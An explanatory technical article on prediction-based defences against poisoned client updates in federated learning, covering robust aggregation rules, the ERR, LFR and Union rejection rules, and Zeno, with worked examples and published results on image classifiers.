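# Prediction-based defences against poisoned updates in federated learning

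## Federated learning, poisoned updates and what a held-out dataset can tell the server

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the clients that hold them. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results into a new global model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank among the uses of federated learning.

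Because the data stay with the clients, the server cannot directly check that a client's update came from honest training. A malicious client can poison the model by sending parameters meant to damage it. Prediction-based defences test each client's contribution before using it. The server, or someone acting for it, runs the updated model on labelled examples that the client did not supply (a validation set), measures how good the predictions are, and admits only the clients that pass.

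### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. A round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters of the global model.
2. Each chosen client runs stochastic gradient descent on its own examples. It takes a small batch, works out which change of the parameters would lower the model's loss on that batch, makes a small step that way, and repeats, often for several passes over its data.
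3. The client sends the server its new parameters, or the change from the old ones. This is the update.
4. The server averages the updates, weighting each client by its number of examples, and the average becomes the next global model.

In symbols, if client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the round's $n$ examples and returns parameters $w^k$, the new global model is $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w^k$.

The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the updates. If the rule is an average, there is no limit on how much one client can change the result. Suppose ten clients of equal weight each report a single number, and the nine honest ones send 1. If the tenth sends 991, the average is 100, and by sending a different number it could produce any other average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that when a rule multiplies the updates by fixed non-zero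 weights and adds them up, one malicious client can make the output equal any vector. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant that may behave in any way.) Hitting an exact target requires knowledge of the honest updates, which they assume the attacker has, but disrupting training requires much less knowledge.

### Poisoned data, poisoned updates and backdoors

An attacker can corrupt an update through data poisoning, which alters the examples or labels on the clients it controls and lets them train as usual, or through model poisoning, which changes the parameters directly. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes model poisoning as most prevalent in federated learning, where clients send their own model updates to a server. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, adds a hybrid class that tampers with both the data and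 the training.

Manipulating updates directly is usually a stronger attack than poisoning the training data, because honest training on bad data limits how far the parameters can stray. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, manipulated updates to raise a digit classifier's error rate from 0.11 to 0.75, even though the server used a rule designed to resist such clients. Data poisoning had limited success in the same study. A server that tests predictions can check for both attacks in the same way, because in either case it receives a set of parameters it can test.

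The attacker's goal matters much more, because held-out data are better suited to defending against untargeted poisoning than against backdoors. Untargeted poisoning aims to make the global model useless by making it wrong on inputs in general. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on chosen inputs, such as cars photographed against a striped background or images that carry a small added pattern. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a single attacker, selected in a single round, brought the global model to 100% accuracy on the attacker's hidden task. NIST notes that untargeted attacks usually show up in standard performance measures because they degrade them so much. A backdoored model gives correct answers on ordinary validation examples, so an accuracy test will miss the backdoor unless the validation set happens to contain the chosen inputs.

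### How many attackers, and what they know

Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients, and note that an attacker with more could easily manipulate the global model. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that leading attacks assumed up to 25% of clients were malicious, which would be about 250 million phones for a keyboard app with about a billion installations. Leading defences allowed for up to 50%.

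Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested far smaller shares of malicious clients. With plain averaging, and one client in ten thousand sending manipulated updates, accuracy on a dataset of handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4%. With one in a thousand poisoning only its data, it fell to 81.4%. They call this "highly robust", which overstates it given the ten-point loss, but the damage is far short of the total control that the theory allows. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They calculate that if the server randomly draws 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of its own selected. They argue for tests with 1% to 10% malicious clients. In their own tests, several attacks that had looked strong either lost their effect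 or visibly reduced ordinary accuracy.

These percentages mean something different in a federation of ten hospitals, where one bad member already makes up 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 platforms and simulators and list a robust aggregation rule as a security guarantee for only three.

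Assumptions about what the attacker knows also vary widely. Fang and colleagues distinguish full knowledge, where the attacker has every client's data and updates, from partial knowledge, where it has only those of the clients it controls. Blanchard and colleagues assume the worst case, in which malicious clients know the whole system, read the honest updates and collude. Chen and colleagues object that an attacker who waits to read the honest updates depends on the slowest client and may miss the round. Assuming that the attacker knows the aggregation rule is more modest, since, as Fang and colleagues point out, a service provider may publish it to win trust. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes its updates to pass it. NIST places such attacks in its strongest category, "white-box". Researchers normally assume that the server is honest and that the attacker cannot access its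 validation data.

### Rules that compare clients with one another

One family of defences keeps the rest of the training round as it is but replaces the average with a rule less sensitive to odd updates. Suppose five clients each send an update for a single parameter. Four honest clients send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a malicious one sends 50. The average of the honest updates is 1.025.

- The mean of all five is 10.82.
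- The coordinate-wise median sorts the values of each parameter separately and takes the middle one, here 1.1.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Without 0.7 and 50, the result is about 1.13. The share dropped at each end has to be at least the share of malicious clients.
- Krum looks at whole updates. For each one it adds up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of malicious ones to tolerate, and it adopts the single update with the lowest total. With $f=1$ it picks 1.1.

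Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, and Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and the trimmed mean. Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f+2$ and honest updates that are independent draws from one distribution (IID). Real federations often fail the second requirement because the data on each person's phone reflect that person's habits. McMahan and colleagues state that if examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's expected loss would equal the overall loss, but when the data are non-IID, a client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of it.

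Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give an example in which an odd number of honest clients hold alternately $+1$ and $-1$, so the true mean is close to 0. The median and Krum both return $+1$ or $-1$, because no client holds a value near the mean. The same thing happened when they trained on handwritten digits with some classes much rarer than others. They also tested malicious clients that sent exact copies of one honest client's update to exaggerate its influence. No filter can pick out such a copy, because it is identical to an honest update.

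| Test accuracy (%), Karimireddy and colleagues | No attackers, IID | No attackers, non-IID | 20% copying, IID | 20% copying, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79 | 98.75 | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 93.16 | 91.53 |

On non-IID data, the median and Krum did worse than having no defence, even when nobody attacked. Without an attack, the models learned only the two or three most common classes. This does not apply to every defence, since centred clipping (bottom row), which shortens any update that lies far from a running estimate of the average, hardly suffered. Karimireddy and colleagues also repair the older rules by averaging the updates in small random groups before applying the rule. The group averages resemble one another more than single updates do, but one malicious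 client corrupts its whole group's average, so a larger share of the rule's inputs is bad.

Better rules cannot remove the difficulty altogether. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, observe that a malicious client looks the same as an honest one whose loss is an outlier, so any guarantee has to assume some limit on how much honest clients differ. They describe that limit with two constants. $G$ covers the disagreement between honest gradients that remains even at the best possible model, and $B$ covers disagreement that grows with the size of the average gradient. An earlier theorem that they restate shows that no algorithm can guarantee anything useful unless

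$$\frac{f}{n} \le \frac{1}{B^2+2}.$$

The limit is one half of clients when $B=0$, one third when $B=1$, and one tenth when $B^2=8$. Even below the limit, an error proportional to $G^2$ remains, and further training does not remove it. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) starts from the same problem, that the server has to distinguish differences among honest clients from attacks without knowing which clients are honest.

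When most clients are malicious, comparing their updates fails for a simpler reason. Suppose six out of ten clients agree on a false update. The server can't tell from the updates alone that the other four are honest, because six honest clients and four attackers could send exactly the same ten updates.

### Testing predictions on outside data

The server can settle such a case with a dataset that did not come from the clients under test. If an update makes the model worse at recognising real, correctly labelled examples, that is evidence against the update, however many other clients sent similar ones. The theorem above does not rule this out, because it concerns a server that learns about the task only through its clients. A server with enough clean data of its own could train a model without them.

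Several designs use a held-out dataset to tolerate more than 50% malicious clients. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean dataset, and the reported models withstood attacks by a large fraction of malicious clients. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) assumes only one honest client per round and a trusted server that can score every update. In *FedGuard* (2025), which is meant for malicious majorities, the server runs clean samples through each client's model and records how confident its predictions are. A classifier that the server has trained beforehand on simulated honest and malicious clients then uses these records to label each client honest or malicious. If it labels every client in a round malicious, the server still keeps the one with the smallest measured prediction error.

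The weak point of this defence is the source of the validation data. McMahan and colleagues proposed federated learning partly because the data a server can easily get are a poor substitute for users' own data. For example, people write chat messages differently from encyclopedia articles. A validation set drawn from such substitutes can penalise honest clients for having different data. An update from a phone whose owner types in Portuguese may well make the model worse on an English validation set, and a strict test would then falsely reject it. Non-IID data are therefore a problem for outside tests too, and how much of a problem depends on how well the validation set represents the clients. Testing updates individually also conflicts with privacy, because the server has to read each one, whereas secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that some platforms offer, reveals only their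 sum.

The result of a test also depends on what the server measures. Validation error is the share of validation examples the model classifies wrongly. Validation loss is the average penalty on the model's predicted probabilities, usually the cross-entropy. For one example, the cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right label.

Loss can reveal damage that the error rate misses. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a cat, and a client's update lowers it to 0.6. The model still answers "cat", so the error is unchanged, but the loss on that picture rises from 0.105 to 0.511. If the probability fell to 0.4 and "dog" were the only alternative, the model would answer "dog" and the error would rise, with the loss at 0.916. Loss can also change by smaller amounts, whereas the error on 100 validation examples can change only by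 whole percentage points.

Loss also has a drawback, because a few confident mistakes can dominate it. An example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.01 adds 4.605 to the total loss, as much as about 44 examples at 0.9. An honest client with an overconfident model can look much worse by its loss than by its error. Fang and colleagues built a rejection rule on each measure, ERR on error and LFR on loss.

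### Two meanings of "prediction" and two kinds of whitelist

So far "prediction" has meant a model's output on a held-out example, but some papers use the word for the server's forecast of a client's next update. *PoiCGAN* (2026), a paper about a poisoning attack, mentions earlier defences of both kinds. One checks local models on a validation set and uses only those that do well. The other, which the paper calls "prediction-based", estimates each client's next update from its past ones and flags the client if its actual update is far from the estimate. Forecasting needs no labelled examples, but it does need a history for each client. *PoiCGAN* objects that both defences work only if malicious models differ visibly enough from honest ones.

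Whichever test the server uses, the result is a whitelist, the set of clients whose updates it admits. With a per-round whitelist, the server scores the updates that have just arrived, combines those that pass and starts afresh in the next round. Loss-based client clustering does this when it keeps only the best-scoring updates. A standing whitelist carries over from round to round. In *EnCAgg* (2026), the server starts with at least two clients known to be strictly benign and filters the other clients' gradients by comparing them with theirs.

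A standing list of trusted clients saves work because the server does not have to test them every round, but clients may try to get onto it dishonestly. In *EnCAgg*, attackers decide in each iteration whether to poison or to send genuine gradients and gain trust. Under a per-round list, past good behaviour does not help a client, because the server tests every update in every round. This takes more work, and it also discards the record of a client that repeatedly comes close to the threshold. That record may be thin anyway in a large federation. A server that picks a tenth of its clients each round receives an update from any one of them about once in ten rounds, and a keyboard app with a billion installations would receive updates from most phones far less often.

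## Rejecting updates by their effect on validation error and loss: ERR, LFR and Union

In both ERR (Error Rate based Rejection) and LFR (Loss Function based Rejection), the server compares how well the global model would predict the validation set with and without each client's update, and rejects the clients whose updates do the most harm. Fang and colleagues adapted the two rules from RONI and TRIM, older defences that remove bad examples from a training dataset.

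### From bad examples to bad clients

RONI, short for Reject on Negative Impact, comes from research on spam filters. A spam filter learns from the email it receives, so an attacker can poison it by sending email. To test a suspicious message, the defender trains the filter with and without it, then compares the two versions on other messages with known labels. The defender rejects the message if it clearly lowers accuracy. RONI stopped messages that contained a whole dictionary, because these made the filter less accurate on mail in general. It did much worse against messages meant to get one particular future email blocked, because the harm seldom showed on the test messages. Accuracy tests miss backdoors in federated learning for the same reason.

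TRIM works without a validation set. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed it for linear regression, where a model predicts a number such as a house price or a drug dose. Suppose the training data contain $n$ genuine points and $p$ poisoned ones. TRIM looks for the $n$ points that a single model can fit best:

$$\min_{\theta,\, I} L(D^I, \theta) \quad \text{subject to } |I| = n,$$

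where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $I$ for the set of points kept and $L$ for the loss on those points. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates. It fits a model to $n$ random points, measures how far each of the $n+p$ points lies from the model's prediction, keeps the $n$ closest, fits again, and stops when the loss no longer changes. Some poisoned points may survive, but only those that lie close to the genuine ones and so do little damage.

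Jagielski and colleagues proved that if $p = \alpha n$, the best solution of this problem gives a model that fits at least $(1-\alpha)n$ of the genuine points with a mean squared error at most $1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ times that of a model trained on clean data. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the factor is 1.25. The alternating procedure can stop at a worse solution, but in most of their experiments the ratio of the two errors stayed below 1.01.

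The procedure requires $p$, which a defender normally doesn't know. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, object that the original tests used the true value. They poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and gave TRIM estimates ranging from 0% to 10%. Test error rose when the estimate was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed genuine points. Their version, iTrim, searches for the right fraction.

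Before ERR existed, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) applied RONI's comparison to single client updates in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*. They trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of one digit, and five colluding clients that labelled 1s as 7s. The server had 10,000 validation images spread evenly over the digits, and it rejected updates that scored below zero. Over 3,000 rounds, every client except the honest one with the 1s scored below zero every time. A client that has only 3s pushes the model towards answering "3", which reduces accuracy on the other nine digits whether or not the client is honest. The result is a worst case, because one digit per client is about as non-IID as data can be, but a small validation set can't explain it.

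### The algorithm and its cost

For either rule the server needs a validation set, an ordinary aggregation rule such as the trimmed mean, and a number $c$, an upper bound on how many clients are malicious. In a round with $m$ clients, ERR works as follows:

1. The server aggregates all $m$ updates into a model $A$ and measures its validation error $E_A$.
2. For each client, it aggregates the other $m-1$ updates into a model $B$ and measures the validation error $E_B$.
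3. It computes the client's error impact, $E_A - E_B$. A positive number means that the model makes more mistakes with the client than without it.
4. It drops the $c$ clients with the largest impact and aggregates the remaining updates into the next global model.

LFR replaces the error with the cross-entropy loss and ranks clients by $L_A - L_B$. Under Union, the server runs both rules and removes every client that either rule selects for removal, so it removes between $c$ and $2c$ clients.

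LFR has more in common with RONI than with TRIM, which Fang and colleagues present as its ancestor, because LFR and RONI both compare a model with and without one contribution on held-out data. Like TRIM, LFR uses the loss and discards a fixed number of items. ERR also discards a fixed number, so the server rejects $c$ clients in every round, unlike a defender using RONI, who can reject nothing if nothing seems wrong. Neither ERR nor LFR requires retraining, because the server only recombines updates it already has.

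Model $A$ is the same for every client, so $E_A$ does not affect the ranking. Sorting clients by impact is therefore equivalent to sorting them by $E_B$, and the defence drops those whose absence leaves the best model. A client's score depends on the model the other updates produce without it, so a harmful update can be scored as harmless if the others would have done the same damage anyway.

The server has to test $m+1$ models per round. With 100 clients and 100 validation images, it makes 10,100 predictions per round, or about five million over 500 rounds, which takes little computation for a small model. But the work grows with the number of clients multiplied by the number of validation examples, so 1,000 clients and 10,000 images would require about ten million predictions in every round. Aggregating 101 times also adds computation. With the mean, the server can subtract one update from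 the total each time. Krum uses the distances between all pairs of updates (4,950 pairs for 100 clients), which the server can compute once and reuse. Union needs hardly any extra work, because the same predicted probabilities give both the error and the loss.

### Results on handwritten digits

Fang and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier that gives each digit a probability. Of the 100 clients, 20 were malicious, and all 100 took part in every round. The data were moderately non-IID because the clients formed ten groups, one per digit, and half of the images of each digit went to the matching group. The validation set was 100 images drawn at random from the test data.

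The conditions favoured the defence. The attacker knew the data and models of the 20 clients it controlled and wanted to raise the overall error. It aimed its updates at one aggregation rule, either Krum or the trimmed mean, and did not account for ERR or LFR. The server also dropped exactly the right number of clients.

| Test error rate, Fang and colleagues | Attack aimed at | No attack, no filter | Attack, no filter | ERR | LFR | Union |
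|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | Krum | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

LFR completely undid the attack on both the trimmed mean and the median. ERR barely helped the trimmed mean and made the median worse than it was with no filter. No filter made Krum accurate, and even with Union the model got almost half of the digits wrong. In the bottom two rows, the attack was weak and aimed at a different aggregation rule, and every filter increased the error. Fang and colleagues attribute such increases to the server dropping honest clients by mistake.

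When there was no attack, the filters left the error at 0.12 for the trimmed mean, 0.13 for the median and 0.14 for Krum, even though the server discarded at least 20 honest updates in every round. MNIST is an easy task, and 80 clients evidently supplied enough information to learn it.

### Why the loss worked where the error did not

Fang and colleagues report this pattern but don't test its cause. The definitions suggest an explanation, but this is an inference, not one of their findings.

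With 100 validation images, the error can only change in steps of 0.01. One client out of 100 has a small effect on the aggregate, so removing it will often change no predicted digits, and otherwise perhaps one or two. Most clients therefore share a few scores, such as $-0.01$, $0$ and $0.01$, and the server has to choose among ties for many of the 20 clients it drops. The loss changes continuously, so if including a malicious client lowers the probability of the right digit from 0.600 to 0.599 on every image, the server can rank that client as more harmful than one that does no harm.

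Robust aggregation rules make the differences smaller still. Suppose five clients send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and a malicious 50 for a single parameter. If the server uses the mean, removing the malicious client gives 1.025, while removing the client that sent 1.3 gives 13.2, so the comparison exposes the attacker. If the server uses the median, both removals give 1.05. The median doesn't depend on how far out an extreme value lies, so comparing the results with and without each client can't distinguish the malicious 50 from the slightly high 1.3.

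LFR probably still works because the model has so many parameters. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850, and a client that works against training lies on the wrong side of the median for most of them. Removing it shifts thousands of medians slightly in the right direction. An honest client lies on the wrong side for some parameters and the right side for others, so the effects of removing it partly cancel. The loss reflects the combined effect of these small shifts, while the error changes only if they change the digit predicted for an image.

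Ties alone don't explain why ERR made the median worse. A server that dropped 20 clients at random would remove four attackers on average, leaving 16 among 80, the same 20% as before. The increase from 0.19 to 0.25 suggests that ERR removed fewer attackers than random removal would have. When many scores are equal, the outcome can depend on arbitrary details such as the order in which the software lists the clients, but the published results don't show whether that happened here.

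### How colluders hide one another under Krum

Krum adopts a single client's update. Removing any other client usually doesn't change that choice, so nearly all clients have an impact of zero even when nobody colludes. Collusion removes most of the remaining information, because if the malicious clients send almost the same update and Krum adopts one of them, removing the client that sent it leads Krum to adopt another malicious client's nearly identical update.

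Suppose ten clients each send the server one number. Seven honest clients send 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 11, which average 6, and three colluding attackers all send 2. The model's loss at a value $w$ is $(w-6)^2$, so 6 is the best value. The server runs Krum and allows for three attackers, so it scores each number by adding up the squared distances to its five nearest neighbours.

- With all ten clients, each colluder scores $0+0+1+1+4=6$. The best honest score belongs to the client that sent 3, with $1+1+1+1+4=8$. Krum adopts 2, and the loss is 16.
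- Without one of the colluders, Krum counts four neighbours. The other two colluders score $0+1+1+4=6$ and the client that sent 3 scores 7. Krum adopts 2 again, so the colluder's loss impact is $16-16=0$.
- Without the honest client that sent 1, each colluder scores 5 and the client that sent 3 scores 4. Krum adopts 3, and the loss falls to 9. This client's impact is $16-9=7$.
- Without any one of the other honest clients, Krum still adopts 2, and the impact is 0.

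The only client with a positive impact is honest. If $c=3$, the server drops that client first and then chooses two more to drop from the nine tied at zero, which it can do in 36 ways. Krum, still set to allow for three attackers, selects 2 again in 33 of them, because the attack fails only if both of those two clients are colluders.

In the attack that Fang and colleagues used against Krum, the malicious updates differed slightly from one another. The impact of the adopted one would then be tiny and could have either sign. If its replacement were slightly worse, the malicious client would even appear useful. Fang and colleagues also found that Krum becomes more likely to adopt a malicious update as these updates get closer together, so the closeness that hides the colluders also strengthens the attack. This fits the poor results for Krum in the table but doesn't fully account for them, since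 the filters did reduce the error from 0.72 to between 0.48 and 0.62. Lucky choices among tied clients may explain part of that reduction, and they are more likely with Union because it can drop up to twice as many clients.

The weakness is familiar from research on data valuation, which tries to measure what each training example contributes. ERR and LFR use the same calculation as that field's "leave-one-out" score. As *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) points out, if two copyright owners hold nearly identical data, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both score close to zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives an example with several clusters of points, in which only a point with no neighbours gets a nonzero score. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) derives a general result for a simplified model of learning.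 If every kind of example occurs at least twice, every example scores exactly zero, and picking the top few means breaking ties arbitrarily.

All three papers compare this score with the Shapley value, which averages what an example adds over all the groups it could join. If one kind of example is worth $\rho$ in total and occurs $m$ times, each copy gets $\rho/m$. If a server scored clients this way, the average would include groups that contain only one of the colluders, where its harm could show. But the number of groups doubles with every client, and 100 clients form about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ groups, so a server could only try a sample.

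The rule called Zeno scores each update on its own. This takes much less computation, and a twin can't hide an update that the server tests separately. But it brings back the problem with unusual honest clients. In the example above, the colluders' value of 2 has a loss of 16, while the honest values 1 and 11 each have a loss of 25. A server that dropped the three updates with the highest loss would remove two honest clients and only one attacker.

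### Choosing how many clients to drop

Fang and colleagues assume that the server knows $c$, and note that Krum and the trimmed mean also depend on this knowledge. *FedVal* (2023) ranks LFR among the stronger defences against poisoning but names this assumption as its main fault. If the server sets $c$ too low, it accepts some attackers' updates in every round, however well it ranks them, and if it sets $c$ too high, it rejects updates from honest clients.

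Random client selection makes it harder to choose $c$ well. If 50 of 500 clients are malicious and the server draws 50 for each round, it will draw five attackers on average, with a standard deviation of about two. With $c=5$, the server will often let at least one attacker through, even if its ranking is perfect. With $c=10$, it will seldom do so, but it will drop about five honest clients in a typical round.

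A newer defence, *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), shows the same trade-off. The server keeps one example per class and measures how well each client's model separates the classes in its internal representation. It then drops a fixed share of clients, starting with those whose models separate the classes worst. With 10% malicious clients and a difficult 100-class image dataset, accuracy under one attack was 40.7% when the server dropped 20% of clients, 43.6% when it dropped 30% and 40.6% when it dropped 40%. The best setting was three times the true share of attackers, so knowing that share would not have been enough to choose it. The server had to drop extra clients because some malicious ones ranked among the honest ones.

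False rejections tend to fall on honest clients with unusual or new data, because the server drops the updates that fit the validation set worst. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that both rules therefore make the global model slower to adapt to new data. Their test would hardly have shown this effect, because they averaged the error rate over all digits and the data did not change during training.

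### The size of the validation set

A hundred images give only a rough estimate of a model's error rate. If the true rate is 0.12, the measured rate will fall between about 0.06 and 0.18 on 95% of randomly drawn sets of that size. ERR's comparison of $A$ and $B$ is more precise than this range suggests. The server tests both models on the same images, so only images that one model classifies correctly and the other misclassifies add noise to the difference in their error rates.

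Even so, the noise can easily be larger than the effect of one client. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 images, including a certain client makes the model get 11 wrong it would otherwise get right, and 9 right it would otherwise get wrong. The true error impact is 0.2 percentage points. On 100 images, the measured impact has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, seven times as much. The server would need about 20,000 images to bring the standard deviation down to 0.1 points, half the true impact.

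Wu and colleagues make this objection to accuracy tests in general. They recorded clients' models, some of them malicious, in the fifth round of training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Measuring accuracy on 100 images separated malicious models from honest ones less well than their own measure did with 10 images. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when honest models also perform poorly.

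LFR's success with the trimmed mean shows that 100 images can be enough if the task is easy and the server measures the loss. More images would reduce the noise for both rules but would not help with a mismatch between the validation set and a client's data, as Fung and colleagues found with 10,000 images.

If the server keeps the same validation images throughout training, the noise doesn't average out over the rounds. A client with mostly 4s, for example, is at a disadvantage in every round if the set contains few of them. A hundred images drawn at random contain ten of each digit on average, but having only six or seven of some digit is quite normal. Drawing a new sample each round would spread this disadvantage among clients, if the server has enough labelled data.

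### How later papers define and score the rules

Later papers use the names loosely, so a score reported under one name may belong to a different method. Wu and colleagues compare their method with one they call RONI, but their description matches ERR. It computes the global model's error with and without each client and removes the clients with the largest impact. They ran it on CIFAR-10 with 500 clients, 10% of them malicious, drew 50 clients per round, and recorded the highest accuracy the model reached. The results below are for moderately non-IID data.

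| Best accuracy (%), Wu and colleagues | Plain average | ERR (under the name "RONI") | FedGraM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang attack | 38.69 | 74.33 | 73.72 |
| MinMax | 48.57 | 62.97 | 72.72 |
| MinSum | 18.00 | 23.33 | 71.26 |
| MPAF | 28.48 | 33.01 | 73.41 |

ERR fully withstood the attack that Fang and colleagues designed against the trimmed mean, although it had achieved little against the same attack in their own test. The two tests used different models, datasets and shares of attackers, so the results don't contradict each other. ERR was close to useless against MinSum and MPAF. MinSum keeps its malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as the honest ones are to each other, and MPAF uses fake clients that all pull the model towards the same bad model.

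Masking may also occur here, in a form that doesn't depend on Krum. With about five attackers in a round, removing one leaves four, which may be enough to keep the model near the 10% accuracy of random guessing. The error would then be the same with or without the fifth, so each attacker would look harmless. Wu and colleagues did not examine this, but ERR did become weaker as the number of attackers grew. Under MinMax, its accuracy was 70.6% with 5% malicious clients, 64.7% with 10% and 48.5% with 15%.

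FedGraM scores each model separately, which protects it from masking, but it is still vulnerable to attackers who know the rule. When the malicious clients trained their models to score well, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with nearly IID data fell to 22%. Taking the trimmed mean of the surviving updates instead of their average restored it to 72%.

*Beyond Denial-of-Service* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes Union as rejecting an update only if both its error and its loss are abnormal, whereas under the original rule either one is enough. It also describes ERR and LFR as flagging updates with significantly higher error or loss, which suggests a threshold, but the original rules always drop the top $c$.

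The two versions of Union can give very different results. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, LFR identifies all of them, and ERR, because of ties, picks 20 clients at random. On average, four clients will be on both lists. The original Union then drops 36 clients, made up of all 20 attackers and 16 honest clients. If the server rejects only clients on both lists, it drops four attackers and admits the other 16.

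## Ranking updates by how much they lower the loss: Zeno

Zeno scores each client's update separately. The server applies the update to the current model and measures how far the loss falls on a few test examples, then averages the updates with the best scores. In *Zeno*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) also gave a convergence theorem for the rule that requires only one honest client. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) later found an error in the proof, which they describe in *Trial and Trust*. The guarantee depends on how many test examples the server uses.

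### The descent score

Zeno assumes a simpler round than federated averaging. Each client computes a single gradient on a small batch and sends it as its update. The server then moves the model from $x$ to $x-\gamma u$, where $\gamma$ is the step size and $u$ the combined gradient. To decide which clients to include, it gives each client's gradient $u$ the score

$$f_r(x) - f_r(x-\gamma u) - \rho\|u\|^2.$$

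- $f_r(x)$ is the current model's average loss on $n_r$ test examples, which the server draws afresh in every round. It is the same for all clients, so it does not affect their order.
- $f_r(x-\gamma u)$ is the loss on the same examples after a step with this client's gradient alone. The first two terms together measure how far the step lowers the loss.
- $\rho\|u\|^2$ is a penalty on large updates. At $\rho=0.0005$, the value in the experiments, a gradient of length 10 loses 0.05. A small faulty step does less harm, and honest steps cancel it more easily.

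In every round, the server drops the $b$ lowest-scoring gradients out of $m$ and averages the other $m-b$, even if each of those increases the loss.

This score does not depend on what the other clients send, unlike LFR's comparison with and without a client. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) restates Zeno for clients that send whole models. In this version, the server compares the old global model with the client's model and penalises the length of the client's full parameter vector. This penalty is a weaker check on unusual updates, because the clients' models all start from the same parameters and their vectors often have similar lengths.

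The same three researchers explain in *Fall of Empires* (2019) that an update close to the true gradient can still move the model in the wrong direction. The median and Krum can guarantee that their output lies within some distance of the true gradient. But if the true gradient is 1 and that distance is 1.5, the output may be $-0.5$, which has the opposite sign. Zeno instead measures directly whether a step lowers the loss.

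The test takes little compute if $n_r$ is small. With 20 clients and four test images, the server computes $21 \times 4 = 84$ losses per round, while Krum needs 190 distances between pairs of updates. The compute needed for each loss or distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

### The convergence theorem

Let $q$ be the number of faulty clients in a round. They may send anything and may collude, and different clients may be faulty in different rounds. Write $F$ for the true loss, averaged over the whole data distribution. The theorem has four conditions:

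- **Unbiased evaluation.** The test loss equals the true loss on average, $\mathbb{E}[f_r(x)] = F(x)$.
- **Smoothness.** A constant $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve upwards, and a constant $\mu$, which may be negative, limits how sharply it can curve downwards.
- **Bounded variance.** Honest gradients equal the true gradient $\nabla F(x)$ on average, with variance at most $V$ and average squared length at most $G$.
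- **Enough rejections.** The server drops at least as many clients as are faulty and keeps at least one, $q \le b < m$.

With $\gamma \le 1/L$, $\rho = \beta\gamma^2/2$ and $\beta > \max(0,-\mu)$, the expected change in the true loss after one round is at most

$$-\tfrac12\gamma\,\|\nabla F(x)\|^2 + \gamma RV + \tfrac12\gamma^2G(L+\beta), \quad \text{where } R = \frac{(m-q)(b-q+1)}{(m-b)^2}.$$

The first term is progress, which is faster where the loss is steeper. The second is the damage that noise and faulty clients can still do, and the third becomes negligible for small steps. Over $T$ rounds with $\gamma = 1/(L\sqrt{T})$, the average of $\|\nabla F\|^2$ is at most $2RV$ plus a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$.

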